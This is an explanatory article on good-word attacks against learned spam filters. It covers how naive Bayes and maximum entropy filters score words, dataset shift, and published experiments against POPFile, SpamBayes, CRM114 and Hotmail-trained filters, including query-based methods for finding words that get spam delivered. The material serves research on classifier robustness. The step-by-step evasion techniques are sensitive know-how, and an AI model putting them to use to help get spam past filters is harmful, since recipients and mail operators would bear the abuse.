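# Evading spam filters with words typical of legitimate mail: vocabulary drift as an attack on learned classifiers

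## How a learned spam filter scores words, and what drift does to it

A spam filter sorts incoming email into spam (unsolicited bulk mail) and legitimate mail, which filter builders call ham. A learned filter does this using examples. Users or staff label past messages as spam or ham, a program counts how often each word occurs in each group, and the filter scores new messages by the words in them. Because spammers choose the words in their messages, they can lower a message's spam score by adding words that are common in ham, without changing the advertisement. Researchers call this a good word attack.

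*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) describes how the attack arose. After filters learned that "Viagra" occurs mostly in spam, spammers wrote "vi@gra" instead. They also started adding words that filters had learned occur mostly in legitimate mail. Later writers describe such additions as distribution drift, a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it meets afterwards. Drift often happens unintentionally as people take up new subjects and new words, but a spammer who adds these words to a message causes it deliberately.

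### From message to score

The filter begins by cutting a message into tokens. A token is a word, or any other piece of the message that counts as one feature. Lowd and Meek's filters, for instance, used all tokens from the subject line and the body, and added features from the message headers. Many filters record only which tokens are present and drop their order. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrate the loss with a sales pitch, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", and a harmless rewording, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks at single words cannot tell them apart. (The rewording has "you" twice, which makes no difference if the filter records only presence.)

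A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind when Lowd and Meek wrote, turns the tokens into a score by way of Bayes' rule. Let X stand for the tokens of a message. The odds that the message is spam are the odds before anyone has looked at it, P(spam)/P(ham), multiplied by a ratio: how often spam contains this combination of words, divided by how often ham does. Nobody can measure that ratio directly, because almost every message is a new combination. The filter therefore assumes that words occur independently of each other within spam and within ham, which is the "naive" step. The program can then replace the frequency of the combination by the product of the frequencies of the single words, and those it can count. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

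log ( P(spam | X) / P(ham | X) ) = log ( P(spam) / P(ham) ) + Σᵢ log ( P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | ham) )

The first term on the right reflects how much of all mail is spam. Each later term is the weight of one word, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in ham. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in ham have negative ones. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the filter classifies the message as spam. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but produces more false positives (ham that the filter classifies as spam), while raising it produces more false negatives (spam that the filter classifies as ham).

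A maximum entropy filter also adds up weights and compares the sum with a threshold. It is logistic regression on words, with log odds λ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢXᵢ, where Xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if not. Naive Bayes computes each word's weight from the counts of that word alone, but maximum entropy training looks for the whole set of weights that makes the known labels most probable given the words, so a word's weight depends on which other words tend to accompany it. Statisticians call naive Bayes a generative model because it describes how spam and ham each come about, and maximum entropy a discriminative model because it describes only the boundary between them.

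Filters in actual use vary the basic method. SpamBayes, a free filter that researchers have often attacked, gives each token a smoothed estimate of the probability that a message containing it is spam. It combines these estimates using Fisher's method, a standard way of merging several significance tests into one, and labels a message "unsure" if the result falls between two thresholds. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace its weaknesses to the assumptions that tokens are independent pieces of evidence and that only the tokens present in a message affect its label.

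### Two added words

Suppose, for example, that spam and ham are equally common, so the first term of the formula is zero. Suppose also that the threshold is zero and the filter ignores absent words. "Pills" occurs in 20% of spam and 0.5% of ham. It is therefore 40 times as frequent in spam, and its weight is the natural logarithm of 40, or 3.69. "Agenda" and "minutes" each occur in 1% of spam and 10% of ham, so each has a weight of −2.30.

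| Words in the message | Score | Odds of spam to ham | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills | +3.69 | 40 to 1 | blocked |
| pills, agenda | +1.39 | 4 to 1 | blocked |
| pills, agenda, minutes | −0.92 | 2 to 5 | delivered |

The spammer left "pills" in the message undisguised, and it still adds 3.69, but two ordinary office words outweigh it. Counting absent words too would change little, since the absence of "agenda" adds only 0.10. Lowering the threshold to −1 would stop the padded message, but it would also stop every legitimate message in which the filter finds no informative words, because such a message scores 0.

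Part of the spammer's gain comes from the independence assumption. Suppose that "agenda" and "minutes" always occur together in real mail, because both come from meeting notices. The second word then adds no evidence, and the correct score for the padded message is still +1.39, but naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice. A maximum entropy filter would divide a total of about −2.30 between the two words and still block the message. This helps only against words that occur together, and Lowd and Meek got spam past both kinds of filter.

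The literature calls a word with a negative weight a good word. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, uses the term "positively connotated words" instead. Their weights are negative because the score measures how much a message resembles spam. Whether a word is good depends entirely on the filter's counts, not on how cheerful it sounds. If spammers write "congratulations" more often than other people do, the word counts against a message, and if "funeral" turns up mainly in private letters, it counts in the message's favour. The same word can therefore be a good word against a filter trained on a law firm's mail and useless against one trained on a hospital's.

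### Which kind of drift this is

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers used many names for the same few things. They proposed the term "dataset shift" for any case where the joint distribution of features x and classes y differs between training and use. For a spam filter, x is the words and y is spam or ham. The difference can be in the class proportions, the word frequencies, or the class that given words indicate.

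A change in the proportion of spam is easy to correct for. The textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a filter that learns from a collection with 50% spam and is then used on mail with only 10%. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift. The word weights remain correct, but the first term of the formula should be log(0.1/0.9), or −2.20, instead of 0. Adding −2.20 to every score fixes the error, so a message with "pills" and "agenda", which the example filter scores at +1.39 and blocks, would score −0.81 and pass.

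Word frequencies can also change without changing how strongly any given set of words indicates spam, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, when a company starts a new project, its mail fills up with terms that were rare in the training data. The filter's weights are as accurate as before, but more of the mail now contains words for which the filter has few training counts.

In concept drift, the same features come to indicate a different class. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who prefer the name concept shift, consider it the hardest kind of shift that researchers have tackled. Their definition depends on whether the class causes the features or the reverse. When the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, concept shift means that the distribution of features within a class, P(x | y), changes while the class proportions, P(y), stay the same. Spam seems to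 fit this pattern, since the sender first decides to advertise something and then picks the words.

Adding good words to spam meets this definition. Suppose that everyone who sends spam about pills starts adding "agenda" and "minutes", and that nothing else changes, including the volume of spam and the wording of ham. Before the change, by the filter's arithmetic, "pills", "agenda" and "minutes" occurred together in one spam message in 50,000 and one ham message in 20,000, so a message with all three was more likely to be ham. Afterwards they occur together in one spam message in five, and the odds that such a message is spam are 4,000 to 1. The correct weight of "agenda" on its own also changes sign. The word now occurs in 20.8% of spam and 10% of ham, so its weight should be +0.73, but the filter still uses −2.30.

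A person who opens the padded message still finds an advertisement for pills with two stray words in it, and calls it spam, as they would have the week before. Given the full text, the rule that separates spam from ham is unchanged and only the mix of messages is new, so this is a covariate shift. But the filter uses only a list of the words in the message, without the context that lets a person tell that "agenda" doesn't belong. Given only that list, the same change is concept drift, because the rule relating words to labels has changed.

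Moreno-Torres and colleagues cite spam filtering as a case in which an adversary works around what the classifier has learned and can introduce any type of shift. If the pill sellers change their wording and also send more mail, word frequencies and class proportions change together. Writing in 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combined shifts aside because they considered them rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Their claim that these shifts are rare is hard to reconcile with their own remark that adversaries tend to produce general, unrestricted shift.

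### A guarantee for one distribution

Papernot and colleagues use the language of drift to explain why a filter's good test results stop applying once a spammer responds. They start from the PAC model ("probably approximately correct"), a standard theory of what learning from examples can promise. The model supposes that every pair of message and label comes from one fixed but unknown distribution D. The best rule h* is the one with the lowest expected error r under D. The learner has only a sample, so it settles for the rule ĥ that does best on the sample. Given enough examples, and a learner that does find such a rule,

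P( |r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The learned filter's error is within ε of the best achievable error, except with a small probability δ. This holds only if new mail comes from the same distribution D as the training mail. The usual test on held-out mail relies on the same assumption, because the held-out messages also come from D.

An attack at classification time leaves the training data unchanged but shifts the incoming mail from D to another distribution, D′. The inequality still holds, but it applies to errors under D, and the filter is now classifying mail from D′. Collecting more mail from D does not help, because it only estimates the old weight of "agenda" more precisely, and the spammer has made that weight obsolete.

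Papernot and colleagues also point out that, even without an attack, the guarantee covers only expected error, so a filter can be badly wrong about very rare messages and still have excellent accuracy. For the example filter, a test set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, would contain an average of 0.35 messages with "pills", "agenda" and "minutes" together. Most test sets of that size would contain none, so the filter's measured accuracy would not reflect how it handles the combination. A spammer can then send a million messages that contain all three words.

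This explanation holds up well, but it does not predict how much spam will get through. That depends on how many good words a spammer can find and how heavy their weights are, so only attacks on real filters could show how much. The explanation also takes D′, the distribution of incoming mail, as given, whereas a spammer may choose it in response to the filter. Barreno and colleagues allow for this in their notation by having the attacker choose a procedure that outputs the distribution and can take the training data and the finished filter as inputs.

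### Evasion and poisoning

A good word attack is a form of evasion: the spammer changes a message at classification time so that a trained filter misjudges it. In poisoning, the spammer influences the training data so that the filter learns the wrong weights. Papernot and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a spammer who puts the same keyword into many spam messages that will become training data, and later sends spam without it. Both attacks make incoming mail differ from the training mail, but poisoning does so by changing the training data.

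How well the trick works depends on the filter, and it is unpromising against naive Bayes. If the filter ignores absent words, the weight of "pills" depends only on the counts of "pills", so the spammer gains nothing by leaving out a planted keyword. If the filter counts absent words, a missing keyword is evidence of ham. Suppose two planted keywords each occur in 90% of the training spam and in practically no ham. The absence of each adds log(0.1), or −2.30, to the score, so a message with "pills" and neither keyword scores −0.92, the same as if it contained "agenda" and "minutes". To reach that score, the spammer must have written nine-tenths of the training spam. If the spammer wrote only a fifth of it, each absence adds just −0.22.

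Detectors that require a complete set of features are more vulnerable. Barreno and colleagues describe a 2006 attack by Newsome and colleagues on Polygraph, a system that learns virus signatures. One of its components looks for features that all the malicious samples share. The attackers planted spurious features in every sample that would be used for training, so the component treated those features as a necessary part of the virus and missed later copies that lacked them. Newsome and colleagues called this a red herring attack.

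Barreno and colleagues also supply the taxonomy that much of the later literature builds on. It classifies attacks along three dimensions. An attack is causative if it influences the training data and exploratory if it only exploits a finished classifier. It violates the system's integrity through false negatives, or its availability through false positives and other disruption. It targets either one particular message or a broad class of them. The first two distinctions give four combinations, and Barreno and colleagues illustrate each with an example from email.

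| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | The spammer rewords or pads spam until a trained filter lets it through | The spammer forges the victim's address as sender, and bounces and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |
| Causative | The attacker sends harmless messages made of the words of a coming spam campaign, so that the filter learns to pass it | The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |

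Good word attacks belong in the top left cell. The label "exploratory" can mislead, because the spammer may not explore anything. Lowd and Meek separate passive attacks, which use no feedback from the filter, from active attacks, in which the spammer learns from which test messages get through. Both belong in this cell. Huang and colleagues also place most of the attacks that spammers are known to use on working filters there. They doubted that spammers could carry out the attacks in the cell below, because a user has to label the attacker's message as ham, and it is hard to trick people into doing that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also separates evasion from poisoning. It lists evasion under integrity violations only, and poisoning under both integrity and availability violations.

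Poisoning a filter requires control over part of its training data. Kearns and Li proved in 1993 that an attacker who freely controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the data can in general keep a learner from getting its error down to ε. For a target of 90% accuracy, that share is about 9%. Evasion has no comparable requirement, because spammers write the whole of every message they send.

One message can, however, both evade the filter and later cause it to block legitimate mail. If users report the padded pill advertisements and the operator retrains the filter on them, "agenda" receives its new weight of +0.73, and the pill spam scores far above the threshold and is caught. But one ham message in ten also contains "agenda", and those without a more legitimate-looking word to offset it will now land in the spam folder.

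## Random and common words against three early filters

Paul Graham, the programmer whose essays made naive Bayes filters popular, expected padding to fail because good words differ from one mailbox to the next. In *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) pointed out that his filter scored a message only by its fifteen most telling words, so neutral words such as "onion" never counted, however many a spammer added. To outweigh "viagra", the spammer would need words much more common in the recipient's legitimate mail than in spam, such as the names of friends or terms from the recipient's work. Graham saw no way for spammers to find out what those words were.

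In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) called the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, a kind of password for writing to him, because it occurred in much of his mail and in none of his spam. One advertisement got through his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl" and a friend's surname. Graham expected most other people's filters to stop it.

The figures Graham printed for that message are less reassuring. His filter gives each word a spam probability, where 0.5 is neutral and anything lower marks a good word. "Quite", "various", "managed" and "difficult" all scored below 0.08. Under his formula, these four ordinary words outweigh the three that counted against the message ("guarantee", "cgi" and "prices") by about four to one. Even without knowing Graham, a spammer could guess that "quite" is more common in personal mail than in advertising.

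Jeremy Bowers made a similar objection in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, a reply to readers who had defended personal filters. He argued that all filters for the same language share a common core, and that personal words are a tiny part of what each has learned. He therefore expected a message written to pass an averaged filter to pass at least 80% to 90% of individual ones, but that figure was a guess. The first tests came in 2004.

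### POPFile, with and without feedback

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the free naive Bayes filter POPFile, attacked it and presented the results at a conference at MIT. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), he recalls that he first added random words to a short spam message. POPFile let through 0.04% of the variants.

He then tried an active attack that used feedback. Each message contained a web bug, an image that the mail program fetches from the sender's server when someone opens the message. Whenever a fetch showed that a message had arrived, he trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in it. After 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through.

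The words that worked included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at a Marriott hotel. If so, the result supports Graham, because the attack took 10,000 messages to find words that worked on one reader's filter. The attack is also easy to block by not loading remote images. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, welcomed the decision to have Outlook Express do this by default for mail from strangers.

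Spammers have easier ways to find personal words, however. Graham-Cumming (2004) looked up the uncommon words that appeared near his email address online, and reported in *spam classification breaker* that about 40% of them were "pure ham" to his filter. Peters had occasionally seen spammers send an advertisement as a reply to someone's post on a public mailing list, with the full post attached. So personal words are not secret, though Graham had assumed they were. But the spammer has to collect them separately for each recipient, which is a lot of work for a business that sends one message to millions of people.

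### Common words against SpamBayes and CRM114

Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), tested words that might work against any user's filter. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages from public collections. They trained CRM114, another free filter, on the same mail, but only on the messages it got wrong, as its documentation advised. Their test message advertised a program that removes spyware and consisted of a sender, a subject, one line of text and a link. Both filters recognised it as spam.

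Wittel and Wu then added between 10 and 400 words, making 1,000 variants at each length. They drew the words either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with some spam-like words removed. The table below shows how SpamBayes classified the variants that it did not label spam. The last column gives the results of the common-word test when they repeated it after adding the original advertisement to the training data.

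| Words added | Dictionary words: ham | Dictionary words: unsure | Common words: ham | Common words: unsure | Common words after extra training: ham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 228 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 516 | 0 | 984 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 978 | 943 | 57 | 735 |
| 200 | 269 | 731 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 858 | 142 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The attack's apparent success depends on what happens to "unsure" mail. Graham-Cumming, summarizing the paper, says that adding 50 common words got spam past SpamBayes. SpamBayes labeled none of those variants ham, but he is right if the mail system delivers everything not labeled spam. In that case, 50 common words got 984 variants through, and 100 random dictionary words got 978 through.

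Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped little. The filter had already given that message the maximum spam score of 1.0, so there was little left to learn from it, and the extra training barely changed the weights of the added words.

CRM114 called none of the variants ham, with either kind of word. Common words even raised its spam scores.

### Why common words work better than random ones

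Most words in a dictionary are rare. A filter treats a word that was not in its training mail as neutral or nearly so, and SpamBayes by default ignores words with a spam probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A dictionary word therefore helps the spammer only if people use it in ordinary mail, which explains why Wittel and Wu needed about four times as many dictionary words as common ones for a similar effect. Random words can even count against a message. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, explain that spammers had already been padding messages with dictionary words, so a rare word in a filter's training mail is more likely to have come from spam than from legitimate mail.

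A filter has plenty of data on common words, and many of them are weak evidence of ham because spam covers few subjects. Graham was surprised to find that "describe" did not occur in any of his 4,000 spam messages. A word with a spam probability of 0.35 has a weight of only −0.62, but six such words cancel the +3.69 that "pills" had in the earlier example.

The SpamBayes developers were sceptical. Montanaro (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, asked on their mailing list why common words had any effect, since most should fall in the range that SpamBayes ignores. In reply, Jeff Epler looked up the 100 most common English words in his filter's database and found few that were more than a little "hammy". But he compared raw counts, and his database apparently held more spam than ham. After a rough correction that assumes "the" is equally common in both, 12 of the words in his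 list count as good words, including "which", "would" and "but", and 13 count as spam words, including "company" and "million".

Adding all of these words would therefore have had little net effect on Epler's filter. Removing the spam words first, as Wittel and Wu did to some extent, would make the filter more likely to classify a message as ham.

### What may have protected CRM114

CRM114 scores sequences of words as well as single words. Padding words are in random order, so "agenda" may be followed by "mountain" and then "seven", a sequence that hardly ever occurs in ham. The added words therefore provide little evidence of legitimate mail, while the advertisement's phrases keep their weight. Wittel and Wu suspected that CRM114 even scored some of the accidental sequences as spam, which would explain the rising scores. In 2002, Graham had suggested scoring word pairs for a different reason.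 He expected "special offers" to be a much clearer sign of spam than "offers" alone.

The experiment cannot prove this explanation, because Wittel and Wu also trained the two filters differently. A filter trained only on its errors learns from fewer messages, so it might learn fewer good words. A later test of SpamBayes by Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, makes that alternative less likely. Meyer trained SpamBayes on public mail, using only the messages it had misclassified or scored as unsure. With 100 common words added, SpamBayes classified 998 of 1,000 variants as ham, so this way of training did not protect it.

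### The objections

Meyer ran that test because he distrusted the original one. His concerns included the edited word list and the training and test mail, which came from different sources. When spam and ham come from different places, a filter can learn to tell the collections apart instead of learning to tell spam from ham. Kenny Pitt added that thousands of ham messages from a public archive probably contain many more common words than one person's mail.

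Meyer repeated the attack on SpamBayes with the same advertisement, changing only the mail on which he trained the filter. When he trained it on every message from the public collections, it classified 781 of 1,000 variants with 100 common words as ham. When he trained it on his own mail, it classified none as ham, even with up to 400 common words. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Graham's argument, and it supports him, although many variants became "unsure", with 495 at 100 words and 903 at 300. When Meyer trained only on messages from his own mail that the filter had misclassified or marked unsure, the number of unsure variants never exceeded 220, and it fell to 82 at 400 words.

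Both developers also complained that the advertisement had almost no headers, the lines that record a message's sender, route and software. Spam filters draw much of their evidence from headers, and Graham thought that headers and web addresses were enough to identify most spam. Without headers, a filter starts with little evidence against a message, so added words outweigh that evidence more easily. The test also used a thousand variants of only one advertisement. These give a good idea of how much the choice of added words matters but don't show how other spam would fare, and Wittel and Wu called for a larger test.

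In 2006, Guillion and Graham-Cumming got a real pharmacy advertisement past POPFile, even with its full headers included. POPFile had correctly blocked the original with a spam probability of 0.9998. After they added the word "one" 1,000 times, POPFile classified the message as ham. Its spam probability for "one" was 0.464, almost neutral, but POPFile used every word in a message and counted every repetition as new evidence. Each "one" lowered the log-odds of spam by 0.14, so about 61 repetitions would have brought the odds to even.

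Guillion and Graham-Cumming examined the databases of long-time POPFile users and found that 50% to 80% of the 100 most common words that POPFile did not already ignore were good words. They concluded that repeating one of these common words would work 50% to 80% of the time, although they demonstrated it on only one installation. The flaw is specific to POPFile; SpamBayes counts a word once per message, however often it occurs. To fix it, they proposed capping repetitions, ignoring more of the common words, or ignoring words close to neutral.

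People who ran or sold filters mostly thought padding failed. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, wrote that adding random words or book excerpts had "historically proven a glorious waste of time". He believed spammers had moved on to tricks that stop a filter from reading the words at all. He gave no measurements, and his claim does not cover words chosen for their effect. Graham-Cumming had noticed that opinions followed commercial interest. Companies with Bayesian filters said padding did not work, and their competitors said it did.

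### Filters with many users

Graham's argument is fairly strong for a filter that someone trains on their own mail, but much weaker for a shared filter, because everyone has the same word weights and a spammer needs only one set of good words. Wittel and Wu considered Graham-Cumming's active attack impractical against one person but possibly worthwhile against a large group with a single filter. They also noted that a spammer with an account inside the group's organisation could test messages there.

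Graham recommended personal filters partly for this reason. He accepted that new users might start with a shared "seed" filter, but thought that spam tuned to pass it might still fail against the filters users later trained themselves. He also believed that the few people who answer spam were the least likely to train a filter, and he urged AOL and Microsoft to start every user on one built from everyone's mail. His reasoning implies that the people who answer spam would depend on a shared filter, which is the easiest kind for spammers to tune against.

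One large shared filter nevertheless did well. Blosser and Josephsen (2004), in *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter*, describe a single word list for more than 2,000 accounts at VHA, an American alliance of hospitals. They estimated that it blocked 98% to 99% of spam for over a year, and they saw no significant effect from spammers' padding. An administrator spent about four hours a week correcting the filter with spam that users reported, so good words that spammers used repeatedly could lose their value. Some spammers targeted VHA in particular. While still using simpler filters, Blosser and Josephsen had found that spammers were monitoring which messages arrived and changing them to get through. They saw spammers try to get around the new filter too, but saw none succeed. They still worried that senders could learn which messages had failed, because the server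 refused spam openly.

VHA's staff shared a trade, which may have helped the filter. Their legitimate mail was full of hospital purchasing terms, and a spammer writing to the whole internet would not pad messages with those. Customers of a public mail service have no common trade, and a spammer can open an account there to see which messages arrive.

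## Words chosen to defeat a Hotmail filter

Hotmail, Microsoft's free webmail service, was open to this kind of testing. Lowd and Meek used mail from Hotmail users to measure how many good words a spammer needs, with and without feedback. They attacked two filters they had trained themselves, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, rather than the filter Hotmail was running.

### The mail and the filters

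Volunteers supplied the labels through a programme called the Feedback Loop, described in *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004). Every day, Hotmail picked one message at random from the mail of each of more than 100,000 users and asked the user whether it was spam, which produced tens of thousands of labelled messages a day. Random selection has an advantage over complaints, because people tend to report the spam that offends them most and have no reason to report legitimate mail.

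Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 of these messages, all from before 1 May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages sent to different users the following week. Individual volunteers had labelled too little mail for personal filters, so each filter learned from everyone's mail together. Each filter used just under 290,000 features. Many of these came from the headers, so the SpamBayes developers' complaint about Wittel and Wu's test, that the message had almost no headers, does not apply here.

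Both filters' thresholds were set to block 10% of legitimate mail. This rate looks high partly because of labelling errors, since volunteers sometimes clicked the wrong button or disagreed about what spam is. At this setting, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a false positive rate of 5% and found the filters easier to defeat. A likely reason is that fewer false positives require a higher threshold, so good words have less of a margin to overcome in each blocked spam message. Few mail services would accept losing close to one legitimate message in ten, so the results may understate how well good words work against a filter in normal use.

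To compare the two filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.01 then contributes 1% of what that message needs to get through, and a list of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam delivered.

If a message containing only "pills" were the median spam, "agenda" from the earlier example would have a weight of −0.62 on this scale. Good words in the actual naive Bayes filter were much weaker, and the lowest weight of any feature was −0.13. In the maximum entropy filter, the lowest weight was −0.63.

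### Guessing good words without feedback

Lowd and Meek tried three ways to choose words for a passive attack. The simplest was to pick random words from a dictionary. These made messages look more like spam, because the average dictionary word had a slightly positive weight in both filters. Doubling the margin by which a filter blocked the median spam message would take 132 random words for naive Bayes and 555 for maximum entropy. Random words had also failed against POPFile, and spammers' overuse of them probably explains both results.

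Another way was to use the most frequent words of ordinary English. Spammers rarely have access to large amounts of other people's legitimate mail, so Lowd and Meek used public word counts instead. They took the 1,000 most frequent words from each of three sources: Reuters news articles from 1987, written British English and spoken British English. A fourth list had 865 words from 1992 posts on Usenet, a network of internet discussion groups.

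The last method also used spam, which is easy to collect. Lowd and Meek counted words in a public archive of spam from April 2004 and ranked each word by its frequency in ordinary English relative to its frequency in spam. They kept the top 1,000 words from each source, or the top 250 for Usenet. The table shows how many words the median blocked spam message would need to get past the filter.

| Source of the words | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maximum entropy | Frequent in English but rare in spam, naive Bayes | Frequent in English but rare in spam, maximum entropy |
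|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Lowd and Meek calculated these numbers from the typical weight of a word on each list, not by padding messages. Some of the totals exceed the length of the list, including all eight figures for frequent words except the 845 for Usenet. Graham-Cumming, reviewing the study in 2006, counted common words as ineffective against naive Bayes, which is fair if the advertisement has to remain readable.

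Frequent words do badly because most of them are frequent in spam too. Ranking words by the ratio of their frequency in legitimate text to their frequency in spam removes those, and it also approximates how a naive Bayes filter sets its weights. A spammer who had the filter's training mail and settings could compute its weights exactly. Newswire copy from 1987 is a crude substitute for the private mail of Hotmail users in 2004, but 112 words chosen using it were enough to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes.

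This is strong evidence against Graham's view that spammers cannot find out which words are good, at least where many people share a filter. The word lists contained no names of friends or terms from anyone's work. Lowd and Meek had removed capitalised words from the Reuters list, which removed most proper nouns.

The ratio is a weaker guide to a maximum entropy filter, which does not weigh each word separately. The source that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, so Lowd and Meek's headline figure of 150 words or fewer holds only if the spammer happens to pick the right source for the filter. A spammer who didn't know which filter was in use would do best with the list from spoken English, and would need to add 256 words to be sure of the same result against either.

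### Finding good words by testing the filter

A spammer who gets feedback can do much better. Graham-Cumming's active attack on POPFile used random groups of words, and a spammer learns very little from such messages if the filter blocks them all. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by first building a test message that the filter only just blocks, so that adding one good word is enough to get it through.

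The spammer starts with a legitimate message that the filter delivers and a spam message that it blocks. One word at a time, the spammer removes from the legitimate message the words that aren't in the spam, then adds the words found only in the spam, sending each version to a test account. Eventually the filter blocks a version. The threshold lies between the scores of that version and the previous one, which differ by a single word. If the blocked version scores 0.01 above the threshold, adding any word with a weight below −0.01 will get it delivered.

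In the attack that Lowd and Meek call First-N, the spammer then goes through a dictionary, adding one word at a time to the blocked version. Every word that gets it delivered is a good word, and the search stops after n of them. The search can fail if the two versions differ by a word with a very large weight, because the blocked version may then be so far above the threshold that hardly any single word can bring it down. Lowd and Meek found this to be rare, and the spammer can start again with another pair of messages.

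Best-N searches for the n heaviest good words, though the spammer can see only whether the filter blocked a message. The spammer first finds spam words by adding dictionary words to the version that was only just delivered and noting which ones cause the filter to block it. The spammer then adds one of these spam words to the blocked version, together with each good word in turn. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the spam word. This test splits the good words into a heavier and a lighter group. If the heavier group has more than n words, the spammer discards the lighter group, and if it has fewer, the spammer keeps all of it and goes on sorting the lighter group.

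Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter. The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam delivered and the average number of queries, or test messages, needed to find those words.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, with the best source | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
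| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

First-N often needed fewer queries than its average suggests. In more than 60% of runs, it found 100 good words in under 1,000 queries. Most of Best-N's queries go to testing the dictionary, because testing 23,000 words against both versions of the message takes 46,000 queries before any ranking begins. Lowd and Meek suggested testing only words with very high or very low frequency ratios, which would miss a few of the best words but save most of those queries.

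In one respect, the experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. All 23,000 words in the dictionary had a weight in the filters. A real spammer would not know which words had weights, and so would use some queries on words that the filter ignores.

A larger target justifies more queries. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. A spammer targeting a service as large as Hotmail needs few queries relative to the number of messages that could get through, and can test many words at the same time.

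### Why the more accurate filter was easier to defeat

The maximum entropy filter made fewer mistakes on ordinary mail, but nine words got half of its blocked spam through. Even the low-effort First-N attack on this filter needed fewer words than Best-N needed against naive Bayes. Its good words did not carry more weight on average, with negative weights averaging −0.023 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.024 in the naive Bayes filter. The difference lies in the good words with the most extreme weights, which an attacker can find by testing words.

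This is probably because of how each filter learns. Naive Bayes double-counts evidence, so a typical spam message's score is the sum of many contributions, and any one word contributes little to the total. Maximum entropy training can put a lot of weight on a few words that settle otherwise doubtful cases, which improves accuracy unless someone chooses words to exploit those weights.

Lowd and Meek tried to reduce the large weights by changing the filter's prior, which is an assumption, built into training, about how big weights are likely to be. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, training looks for the weights λᵢ that maximise

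Σ log P(label | words) − Σᵢ λᵢ² / 2σ²

The first sum, taken over the training messages, rewards weights that fit the labels. The second penalizes large weights, and a smaller variance σ² makes the penalty more severe. Lowd and Meek reduced σ² from 0.1 to 0.01, which made the penalty on any given weight ten times as large. Because the penalty grows with the square of a weight, it favours spreading evidence over many words of moderate weight. Shrinking all the weights in proportion would not have helped, because spam would then have scored closer to the threshold too.

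Each attack needed 60% to 100% more words against the new filter. Best-N needed roughly 14 to 18 words instead of nine, still fewer than the 29 for naive Bayes. The number of queries at most tripled. Lowd and Meek thought that a still smaller variance might make the filter even more robust, but less accurate when nobody is attacking it.

### The cheapest way to disguise one message

A list of good words works on any spam message, but it may not be the way to disguise a particular message with the fewest changes. In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how close a spammer who can only query the filter can come to the smallest number of changes that gets a message delivered. They assumed that the spammer has an ideal version of the advertisement, and they counted each word added, removed or disguised as one change.

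If features could take any value, a spammer facing a filter that adds up weights would change only the feature with the most weight relative to how much the spammer minds changing it, and could find that feature by varying each one in turn. The problem is harder with words because they are either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and there are far too many combinations to check.

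The spammer can still get a message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without learning the weights. The search starts from a legitimate message, which is treated as the ideal advertisement with many changes made to it. The spammer undoes any change that isn't needed to get past the filter, and replaces any two changes with a single new one if the filter still delivers the result. The search ends when neither step is possible.

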